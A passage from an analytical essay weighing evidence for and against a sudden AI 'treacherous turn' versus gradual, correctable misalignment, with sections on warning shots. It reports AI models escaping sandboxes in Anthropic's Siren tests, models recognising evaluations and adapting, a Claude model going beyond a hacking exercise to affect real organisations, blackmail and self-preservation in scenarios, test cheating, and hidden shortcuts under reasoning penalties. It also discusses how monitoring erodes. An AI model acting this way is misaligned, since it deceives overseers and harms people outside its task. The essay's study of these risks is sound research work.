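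| Probability of the sharp view at the start | If the threshold could be anywhere in ten doublings | If the threshold is the point where takeover would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1% |

Some versions of the sharp-threshold view can be tested before the decisive moment. A prediction that alignment will break down around the time AI can do a scientist's job could be proved wrong before then, whereas someone who says only that it will break down when AI can overpower everyone has made no prediction that can be checked earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares define their "before" and "after" by whether the AI could kill everyone, so they are entitled to say that good behaviour now hardly affects their argument. It would be dishonest to name an ordinary level of capability, watch AI pass it safely, and then appeal to the definition.

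People who hold the untestable version can't count bad behaviour by weak AIs as evidence for their view, because they say good behaviour is no evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite bad behaviour, including blackmail and cheating by recent models, so they must think that AIs with the wrong goals are likely to show it early. Suppose they gave a 50% chance that some AI would make a clumsy bid for power during the four doublings, while optimists gave 10%. Someone who started out 50% confident in the sharp view would then move to 83% after seeing such an attempt, or to 36% after seeing none.

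### Counting clean trials

People use AI millions of times a day, so four doublings may seem too few to count as the only tests. Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have long faced the question of how much a clean record proves. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For a thousand clean trials, that limit is about 0.3%.

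Testing is too slow for very dangerous systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. An engineer testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

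The bound also applies only if the trials resemble the cases we want to predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call such predictions "sophisticated forms of extrapolation". They warn that the record of one product is weak evidence about another if the new one differs in some important way that nobody has seen before. This is the carry-over problem. A billion harmless conversations with AIs that could not take control would be good evidence about the next such conversation, but there have been no trials with an AI that could take control, and the formula gives no bound when *n* is zero.

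Butler and Finelli give an example of how testing can mislead people about failures that don't occur during the tests. To make software more reliable, engineers can have three teams write separate versions and let the programs vote, so that the system fails only if two of them are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two should coincide about once in three billion hours. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and in an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence would imply. Suppose, then, that two versions really fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system about 300 times safer than it was. Copies of a single AI model have far more in common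 than programs by different teams, so a million conversations with one model are far from being a million independent tests.

Even a test under realistic conditions supports only modest confidence about a much longer period. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. They derive a similar rule for methods of building software. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we generously counted OpenAI's progress in controlling its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as five successes, the rule would leave a one in seven chance that control would fail with the next model, even if that model were of the same kind as the first five.

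None of this makes failure likely. Littlewood and Strigini note that some complex software has proved extremely reliable, though its makers could not have known this beforehand. For example, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Does the argument prove too much?

An obvious objection to the treacherous turn argument is that accepting it would stop us from learning anything from experience. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* makes a careful version of this objection. Some religious believers say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom argues similarly that apparently safe behaviour is no evidence of safety, because a superintelligence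 may have plans beyond our understanding. He calls this Hume's scepticism about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, restricted to AI.

Bostrom says that an AI might also hide how capable it is. Danaher points out that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might then already be superintelligent and waiting for its chance. He thinks this is absurd, but he also sees that one could accept it and conclude that we should stop all AI research at once. He suggests that this may even be the stronger response, since a few tests in an artificial environment are a poor basis for judging what an AI will do outside it.

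The sharp-threshold view can avoid both extremes. It has no quarrel with most induction, because the sun has no more to gain by staying down tomorrow than it had yesterday. An AI with the wrong goals would have something new to gain on the day it could win. The worry about Watson arises only if we suppose that an AI's abilities, as well as its motives, are invisible. Anyone who supposes this gives up the means of saying where the threshold is, and then no evidence could ever bear on their view. It is much more reasonable to say that we can measure roughly what an AI can do but not what it would do with more power. (Current models often recognise tests, which makes even that measurement harder.)

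Barnett and colleagues make the same objection in everyday terms, using the example of the coworker with homemade cookies. In a line-by-line reply to their essay, S.K. argues that no current model could survive without people or take over, so an AI that tried to destroy humanity today would gain nothing.

The coworker differs from the AI because a coworker who wanted to poison the office could do it on any working day. Most of us have known dozens of people who could have poisoned us and didn't, and we know of countless others. That record is why the cookies are reassuring. But all our evidence about AI comes from before it could do the harm we fear. Danaher adds that scepticism about AI need not extend to our friends, because Bostrom thinks an AI could keep up a deception for much longer and more skilfully than a person.

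The coworker example still shows that a motive for murder must have a cause. If we had strong independent grounds for thinking that training gives AIs decent motives, we could trust them with power for the same reason we eat the coworker's cookies.

### If power grows along a continuum

Barnett and colleagues' other main reply is that there will be no single day on which an AI becomes able to win. They ask readers to imagine that people used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent than the last. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but people would have had more than one try at making the technology safe, because problems would show up in earlier generations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons instead. They say it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because the mature dragons will all nod to one another "and then roast you".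 Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own analogy, because nobody has bred superhumanly intelligent people.

The main disagreement is over whether an AI's behaviour would change as gradually as its power. Suppose an AI wants to take control, and failing would be nine times as bad for it as winning would be good. It should try only when its chance of success is above 90%, so its behaviour would change suddenly even if its power grew smoothly. If winning would instead be nine times as good as failing would be bad, it should try as soon as its chance passes 10%. People would then defeat it nine times out of ten and learn that it wanted control.

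An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months has little to lose by trying early. There will also be many AI systems, and some will overestimate their chances. These are good reasons to expect failed attempts first. Bostrom answers that an AI might not care about being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals, and that it might even break down in some reassuring way so that engineers would trust the next system more. But such an AI needs patience, good judgement of its own chances, and confidence about the goals of a system that doesn't exist yet. Holders of the sharp-threshold view therefore have to believe that dangerous AIs will be patient before they are powerful, as well as that there is a gap between weak and strong.

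A commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay gives a precedent for control changing hands suddenly. Early humans were more intelligent than other animals but didn't dominate them until one further step in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* "wreak havoc across the globe". This is a good example of a gradual cause with an abrupt effect, at least from the other animals' point of view. But developers will be monitoring AI and trying to correct it, which no other animal did with human evolution.

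Engineering offers some support for the gradualists' method. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a long series of small improvements could in principle produce an extremely reliable machine, provided that each version stays in use long enough to build up a convincing record and the designers understand how the parts interact. Without that understanding, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that was never meant to bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. AI companies meet neither condition well, because they replace their models every few months and understand little of what goes on inside them.

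### Priors and the burden of proof

When the record so far fits two claims equally well, we have to judge between them by how likely each was to begin with. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about software. If we need a program that will typically run for a million hours without failing, and we can test it for only a thousand, nearly all of our confidence must come from what we believed before the test.

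Barnett's prior comes from the history of technology. Cars, planes and electricity all became much safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. To put rough numbers on this argument, suppose humanity has introduced 1,000 technologies and none has killed everyone. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the next one has about a 0.1% chance of doing so.

That figure assumes that AI is a technology like the others. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it is, but would put the risk at 30% if it is not. Their overall estimate should be:

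**(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 30%) ≈ 3.1%**

Almost all of this comes from the small chance that AI is an exception, so adding another thousand ordinary technologies to the list would not noticeably change it. If they were only 50% sure, the answer would be about 15%. Barnett said several people at MIRI gave answers above 80%. To get that high, someone must be nearly certain both that AI is an exception and that the exception ends in disaster. For example, 90% confidence in each gives 81%.

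The reasons for treating AI as an exception therefore matter much more than the length of the record. One is that an AI, unlike a car, might behave well while it is weak in order to gain power later. Another is that an AI disaster might leave no one alive to fix the problem, whereas car crashes left plenty of people who could make cars safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that training produces goals nobody can predict. They compare it to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream and peacocks their tails. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can act only on genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter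 under their essay objects that developers don't choose those adjustments one by one, but choose a simple measure of success and a standard rule for updating the network, and then see what works. The objection weakens the claim of fine control, but developers also choose what the network learns from, as parents partly do for a child, whereas natural selection involves no choice at all.

These arguments are about how to classify something new, and people can reasonably weigh them differently, but not treat their own classification as the neutral one. In the same discussion, a commenter gave a less than 0.001% chance that within ten years one AI would have more power than all humans and other AIs combined, and described that limit as "just a guess". Someone who started at 0.001% would still put the chance below 1% after seeing evidence that favoured the opposite view by 900 to one.

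Each side tends to say that the other has the burden of proof, but on the question of what to believe, neither is exempt from it. Barnett is right that a claim of near-certain doom needs strong support, and an inability to prove that AI is safe provides very little. But confidence that AI will be safe also needs support, and the history of cars provides it only if AI resembles cars in the respect that matters.

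When deciding what to build, engineers usually put the burden of proof on the builder. S.K. gives the example of an AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. Building it would be a bad idea, even though anyone who predicted doom would probably be wrong. But regulators can't always insist on proof. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation authorities knew no test could show that flight software met their targets, so they approved it based on good engineering practice. British nuclear guidelines were stricter. Under them, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so a plant that needed to be safer than that also needed protection that did not depend on the software.

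## Testing the claim that alignment techniques will keep scaling

"Alignment techniques will keep scaling" means that the methods developers use to make today's AI systems do what they intend will also work on more capable systems. This claim can be tested before the decisive moment, contrary to what the symmetry reply implies, because it covers every model between now and then. If developers used their usual methods on next year's model and it regularly sabotaged their work, the claim would be false, and people would find out before any catastrophe.

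### What the claim has to specify

The claim can fail early only if it says which techniques it covers, how to measure success and how capable the models will be. Here is one version that does:

> Over the next 20 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, every new flagship model trained with today's methods will misuse resources from outside its sandbox in fewer than 2% of test scenarios.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI can reach. Nobody has made this exact prediction, but one flagship model scoring 10% would refute it.

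The word "techniques" is the main obstacle to testing the claim, because developers change their methods with every model. The claim that techniques will keep scaling may mean that present methods will go on working, or that developers will always find methods that work. Barnett and his co-authors, who credit OpenAI's progress to patching, mean something like the second. On that reading, a failure followed by a repair counts as a success, so no single failure could refute the claim unless its proponents also said how long a repair may take or how much harm the failure may do first.

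### What would change the optimists' minds

Some people who find alignment tractable have said what evidence would count against their view. Barak, for example, expects that if alignment work were failing, covert misbehaviour would grow. Critics can look for this, though he does not say how fast it would grow.

An optimist gave a more explicit answer in an online exchange with a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks alignment is still a hard problem. The optimist argued by induction. Today's models are well aligned, and an aligned model can help people align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. The new model will also be weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early. The optimist said it would count against this view if aligning each new model took people more effort instead of less, if values drifted further with each generation,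 or if models no longer improved in roughly equal steps.

These conditions would refute the claim if they were met, and the researcher's reply bears on the one about effort. Anthropic still relies heavily on people reviewing its models directly, which shows that AI has not yet taken over the job, though not that the effort is growing. The condition about equal steps is much harder to judge because the answer depends on the choice of scale. The researcher thinks the steps are getting bigger, but others in the exchange disagreed.

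The condition about drift matters because small losses compound. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance that it survives twenty generations is about 82%. At 95% per generation, it is about 36%. The optimist can answer that people will catch failures and repair them. The researcher worries most about a model that is too weak to take over but helps to build its successor and passes its own goals on to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests for something close to this. AISI says they simulate how models might behave inside AI companies when asked to help with safety research. A series of results from such tests would be more direct evidence about whether alignment techniques will keep scaling than most of the figures companies publish.

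Both people in this exchange thought that current models were well aligned, so further good behaviour from current models could not settle their disagreement.

Anthropic relies on a modest version of the scaling claim. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment pervading its models without anyone knowing is "very unlikely", and gives experience with earlier models as one reason. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", so the company doesn't rule out something very close to what the sharp-threshold view predicts.

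It is less clear what result would make Anthropic change its assessment. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its main goals in public, has no goal for alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that its risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his description, the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have crossed a threshold. He wants the company to say what results on its biology tests would have triggered the next one, and it would be just as useful to know this about misbehaviour. (Mowshowitz worries a great deal about AI, but he tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the current risk from misalignment is low.)

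### Misbehaviour rates across Claude models

The clearest recent series of misbehaviour rates comes from Siren, an Anthropic test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Its more than 1,700 scenarios give models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

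Anthropic counts how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the rate on the strictest count was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Anthropic's latest models. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) gives 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, which came between them.

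杨 also reports that, by the loosest count, the latest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. One could therefore say that they misbehave about 1% or about a quarter of the time, depending on what counts as misbehavior.

On the strictest count, the fall since June is large, and it happened as the models became more capable. For this behaviour over this period, misbehaviour did not rise with capability. But the longer record is uneven. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 3.8% of computer-use tasks when told not to, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 rated the new model slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, though better aligned than most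 earlier Claude models.

AISI then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Two people might have said in April that "alignment techniques will keep scaling" and meant different things. One might have meant that each more capable Claude model would be better aligned than the last, a prediction that Mythos 5 would have refuted by June. The other might have meant that Anthropic would find alignment problems and reduce them within six months, and could point to November's results as a success.

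Some kinds of misbehaviour also become more common while others become rarer. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, even though its Siren score was half that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. But when acting as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Someone making a claim about scaling can nearly always find a measure that improved, unless they have to name the measure in advance.

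The choice of situation matters even more. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1, the misconduct it describes appeared in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In Siren, the same model misused outside resources more than a thousand times as often. Both figures can be right, because Siren is designed to tempt models and most ordinary work isn't. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about routine use, but Siren's figures are more relevant to the decisive moment, which would by definition be a temptation.

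A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model, also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor will cause five times as many incidents if people give it ten times as much work, and each incident may do more damage if the model is more capable.

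Anthropic does not fully know why the Siren rates fell. Its researchers suspect that training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries helped. If so, the models may have learned a general respect for limits, or something narrower about sandboxes. A fair test would use temptations unlike any in the training, and its designers would need to be independent of the people who did the training.

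### Models that suspect a test

All these rates come from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings, says that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the same problem in OpenAI's models.

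A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of its good behaviour was an act. Anthropic has a more demanding measure. Researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of transcripts that scored highly. The table shows these figures beside the strictest Siren count, with models in order of release.

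| Model | Misused outside resources in Siren | Let awareness of a test shape a choice in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 43% |

Misbehaviour fell as test awareness rose, but the table contains some evidence against the pessimist's explanation that awareness caused the fall. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally aware, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources at least seven times as often. Unless awareness affects the two models very differently, something else must explain most of that difference. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different tests, but it suggests that the training changed more than the models' ability to spot a test.

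The right-hand column is bad news in its own right. Anthropic's written principles ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. By that standard, every transcript counted in the column is a failure, and the share of failures has risen from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. If we take the figures at face value, this is a case of an alignment technique doing worse as models improve, judged by its own developer's aim. (cheema finds the wording of Anthropic's report confusing, so the exact share may be misleading.)

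A model that believes it is being tested can look either better or worse than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system that could both deceive and recognise tests might appear benign in evaluations and behave differently afterwards. A model that believes nothing is real may also do things that it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to real systems. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect of such awareness on Mythos 5.2.

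The problem is not new. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's "most aligned" model at the time, was also far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers considered this innocent, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. That may describe the model's character fairly, but judging its alignment requires knowing what it does when nobody is watching.

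Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by altering a model's internal activity so that it is less inclined to think about being tested, and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo Research mentions that evaluators did something like this with Mythos Preview. A low misbehaviour rate that survived such a check would be much stronger evidence. Mowshowitz is still sceptical in *Claude Mythos*, because he thinks a model as capable as Mythos was bound to appear aligned, so its good results are weak evidence of how deep the alignment goes.

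### When the measure improves and the behaviour gets worse

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and Google accidentally tested how far they can trust it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without properly doing the task) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

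According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase was in how many it took. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who measured progress by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

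For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the training process had no access to the model's reasoning. The model kept discussing shortcuts there about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in open discussion. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This is direct evidence that a measure of misbehaviour can improve while the behaviour gets worse. It does not show that this happened with Siren, which records what models do rather than what they write about it. More generally, a falling rate is weaker evidence of improvement if developers have trained against what they are measuring. In the exchange with the optimist, the researcher at Anthropic had raised a related worry that developers might be able to detect misalignment reliably but have no good way to remove it without training against their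 own detector.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. AISI found that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the models it had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. In May 2026, AISI published a paper on how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

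AISI therefore made a worrying prediction about the near future and then published results that bore it out, as critics ask pessimists to do. The prediction doesn't particularly favour the sharp-threshold view, however, since a gradualist could equally expect oversight to weaken little by little. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and treats the weakening of oversight as a reason to improve monitoring rather than abandon it.

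### Six kinds of misbehaviour, read in opposite ways

Yudkowsky and Soares have their own evidence from current models. In the online supplement to their book, they argue that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness", and they list six kinds of behaviour in support:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left itself messages.
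- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users extravagantly after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

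They say their "alien drives" theory predicts this, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human; Hitler, for example, was a real person. They think the list fits a "human drives" theory better, and add that such behaviour is rare.

Each side is comparing its theory with a different rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who expects alien drives would have given an 80% chance to a list like this, someone who expects human drives would also have given 80%, and someone who thinks it is easy to make AIs nice would have given 20%. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, by four to one. But it would favour human drives over easy niceness by just as much, and it would not help us decide whether the drives are alien or human. It is hard to find an item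 on the actual list that would surprise one of the first two people much more than the other.

Neither theory excludes much. If an AI's drives "only mostly coincide with helpfulness", any amount of good behaviour and any kind of bad behaviour fit the theory. Only a model that was always helpful would count against it. The claim that AIs will behave like people also excludes very little, because people have done almost everything, from baking for their colleagues to committing genocide. Both sides also interpreted the list after the events, without having said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien and which as human.

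Yudkowsky and Soares do mention that current models can behave very strangely, in ways that look less human, when someone feeds them exotic inputs designed to make them go wrong. Barnett and colleagues answer that this shows little about superintelligent AIs, because there is no reason to expect anyone to select their inputs this way. They may be right, but their argument gives a reason to ignore the behaviour without showing that it is human, and it sets aside the evidence that would have best tested their theory.

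They do make a testable claim when they write that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and taking shortcuts to a good score. A serious kind of misbehaviour with no such precedent would count against this. The evidence from 2026 so far supports them. An impatient employee might also use a password that someone left lying around, and Anthropic found that the misconduct it observed from Mythos 5.1 in monitored use was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their theory similarly testable by predicting that models will work towards ends that no person would want and that nothing in their instructions suggested. If several generations of capable agents then passed without a case of this, that would count against the idea that models have alien drives.

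The drives could be human, as Barnett and colleagues claim, and still be unsafe. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to allow, then superintelligent AIs with similar morals should be too. But people who favour making humans more intelligent presumably don't have in mind humans who blackmail their colleagues and admire Hitler. The argument therefore depends on the measured rates of such behaviour in AIs being low.

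### If the rates keep falling

Suppose that over the next three generations, the rate of unjustified use in Siren falls from about 1% to 0.1%. Someone who believes that alignment techniques work might have given this an 80% chance. Someone who believes that models mainly learn to behave well in situations that resemble tests would also expect low scores, and might have said 60%. The fall would then favour the first view by a factor of 1.3, or 0.4 bits. If models could not tell the test from ordinary work, the second person might have given the fall only a 20% chance, and it would favour the first view by two bits. Test awareness therefore makes a good result much weaker evidence that alignment techniques work, though the result still slightly favours that view.

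If the rate did not fall, the result would favour the second person by two to one, since the first gave that outcome a 20% chance and the second gave it 40%. The next few system cards could therefore count more heavily against the claim that techniques will keep scaling than for it. Neither result would count for or against the strictest form of the sharp-threshold view.

A continued fall would still show that developers can reduce a problem once they have found it and built a test for it, even as models become more capable, and it would make AI safer for ordinary work. It would be stronger evidence if independent testers found the same fall with temptations the developers had never seen, and if each new model needed fewer hours of human review, as the optimist's induction requires.

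All these tests also depend on someone recognising misbehaviour. That is fairly easy when a model takes a password from outside its sandbox, but much harder when it has designed an experiment or written a proof that no person can fully check, and a subtle fault may be accidental or deliberate. As more of the work becomes like this, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall just because graders are missing more of it.

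## Testing the claim that there will be usable warning shots

When graders miss a fault in an AI system, people may still learn about it from an accident. Many gradualists count on this. They expect some AI to do something alarming while it is still too weak to take control, and they expect people to act on it. Three things have to happen before the decisive moment:

1. An AI system does something harmful or alarming, short of catastrophe.
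2. The people who could act recognise what the event shows about AI.
3. Their response lowers the risk.

Someone can be almost sure that alarming events will come and still doubt that they will be usable warning shots. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an event, a 60% chance that people recognise it if it happens, and a 40% chance that their response helps if they recognise it. The chance of all three is about 22%.

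Several events should improve the odds. If people have a 24% chance each time of both recognising an event and responding well, their chance of doing so at least once in five events is about 75%. But this assumes the five are independent. A government that ignores one incident because it fears falling behind a rival will probably ignore the next one for the same reason.

### What could prove either side wrong

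Gradualists claim that if AI is heading for catastrophe, at least one usable warning shot will come first. A single usable warning would confirm this, perhaps years before any catastrophe. Only a catastrophe without one would refute it, because however many warnings are ignored, a usable one may still come.

Sceptics claim that people will not use any warning. One good example of people using a warning would refute this claim, but nothing can confirm it until it is too late to use one. The claim that alignment techniques will keep scaling could also be refuted early, because it applies to every new model.

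| Claim | What would confirm it early | What would refute it early |
|---|---|---|
| At least one usable warning shot will come in time | One usable warning shot | Nothing |
| Nobody will put a warning shot to use | Nothing | One usable warning shot |
| Today's methods will keep every new model aligned | Nothing | One model that they fail to align |

The symmetry reply is right about warning shots, and if anything it understates how hard the gradualists' claim is to test. That claim can be proved wrong only at the decisive moment, whereas a usable warning shot could prove the sceptics wrong as early as next year.

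Optimists who believe that techniques will scale and warnings will come are even harder to refute. If a new model acted against its developers' instructions, it would refute the scaling claim, but it might also be the warning shot they predicted. Their combined claim is that either the techniques will keep working or people will get a usable warning. It is false only if the techniques stop working and nobody notices or acts in time, which is very close to what the sharp-threshold view predicts.

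We can observe whether a company stopped a training run, whether a government passed a law and whether a similar accident happened again, but not how much the response to a warning shot changed the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. A warning shot can therefore settle the argument early only if the two sides agree on which visible actions count.

### Why sceptics expect people to waste the warnings

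In September 2021, while criticising Christiano's essay on slow takeoff, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide most, but not all, of its actions would not act on its own initiative, because it would not want its operators to catch it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). An earlier, simpler AI might avoid a few things that its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely mistake this for good behaviour and say "Yay what a good AI", and that they were less likely to take fright and back off. Even if they did back off, he expected that they would fail to align the AI and that either they or somebody else would go ahead anyway.

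Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about governments. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that the world was freaking out about Covid too, in its own way. Even so, he said, the FDA still moved slowly, and nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they wanted.

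Soares made the case at more length a year later. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalls telling people in early 2021 to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI. His test was whether they could get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. His argument runs:

1. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was a very loud warning about dangerous viruses.
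2. A ban on gain-of-function research should be far easier to achieve than control of AI. Only a few researchers want to do the work, often with public money, whereas enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead with AI.
3. People tried hard to get a ban or something better and achieved "approximately nothing".
4. So we should not expect governments to respond sensibly to a warning shot from AI.

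He accepted that advisers who understood the danger might have more influence once they were more senior. But he thought anyone relying on this had to explain why such people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Readers disagreed with him about governments' record. One listed cases in which governments had taken strong action, sometimes before any harm occurred, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids and the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to secure Soviet weapons. Another had concluded from the pandemic in Britain that policy was easy to influence. Kokotajlo said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that governments can be good at one problem and bad at an easier one, so there is still some hope, perhaps 10%, of getting a government to behave sanely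 about AI.

A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems. On this view, we should rely on governments only if there are clear signs that outsiders can get one to perform "better than any government ever has in history". Stating a standard in advance is useful, but this one is so high that almost any real response would fall short.

Covid is also an awkward test because scientists still disagree about whether laboratory research played a role in the pandemic, so governments never had to accept it as a warning about laboratories. It is better evidence of how people respond to a disaster when they disagree about its cause than when they agree. The parallels on the other side have a weakness too, because a strong response, like the one to the September 2001 attacks, does not necessarily lower the risk.

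### Why gradualists expect a chance to correct mistakes

Gradualists mainly argue that AI will be powerful enough to do damage before it can win. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential disaster. Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots. The essay argues that this assumption looks less plausible now, partly because AI has turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others. A system like that may well try something it can't carry through. Barnett and colleagues add that people usually make technologies safe by fixing what goes wrong.

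This is a good argument for expecting alarming events, but a much weaker one for expecting people to recognize them as warnings. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved erratically, Branwen wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can see a glimpse of disaster where another sees a small bug that engineers can easily fix.

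According to the essay, people respond to a warning only if they have already worked out what it would mean. Its author, who took ChatGPT as a warning, had spent years thinking about what each new ability would imply, but most of the public had not.

### The event of July 2026

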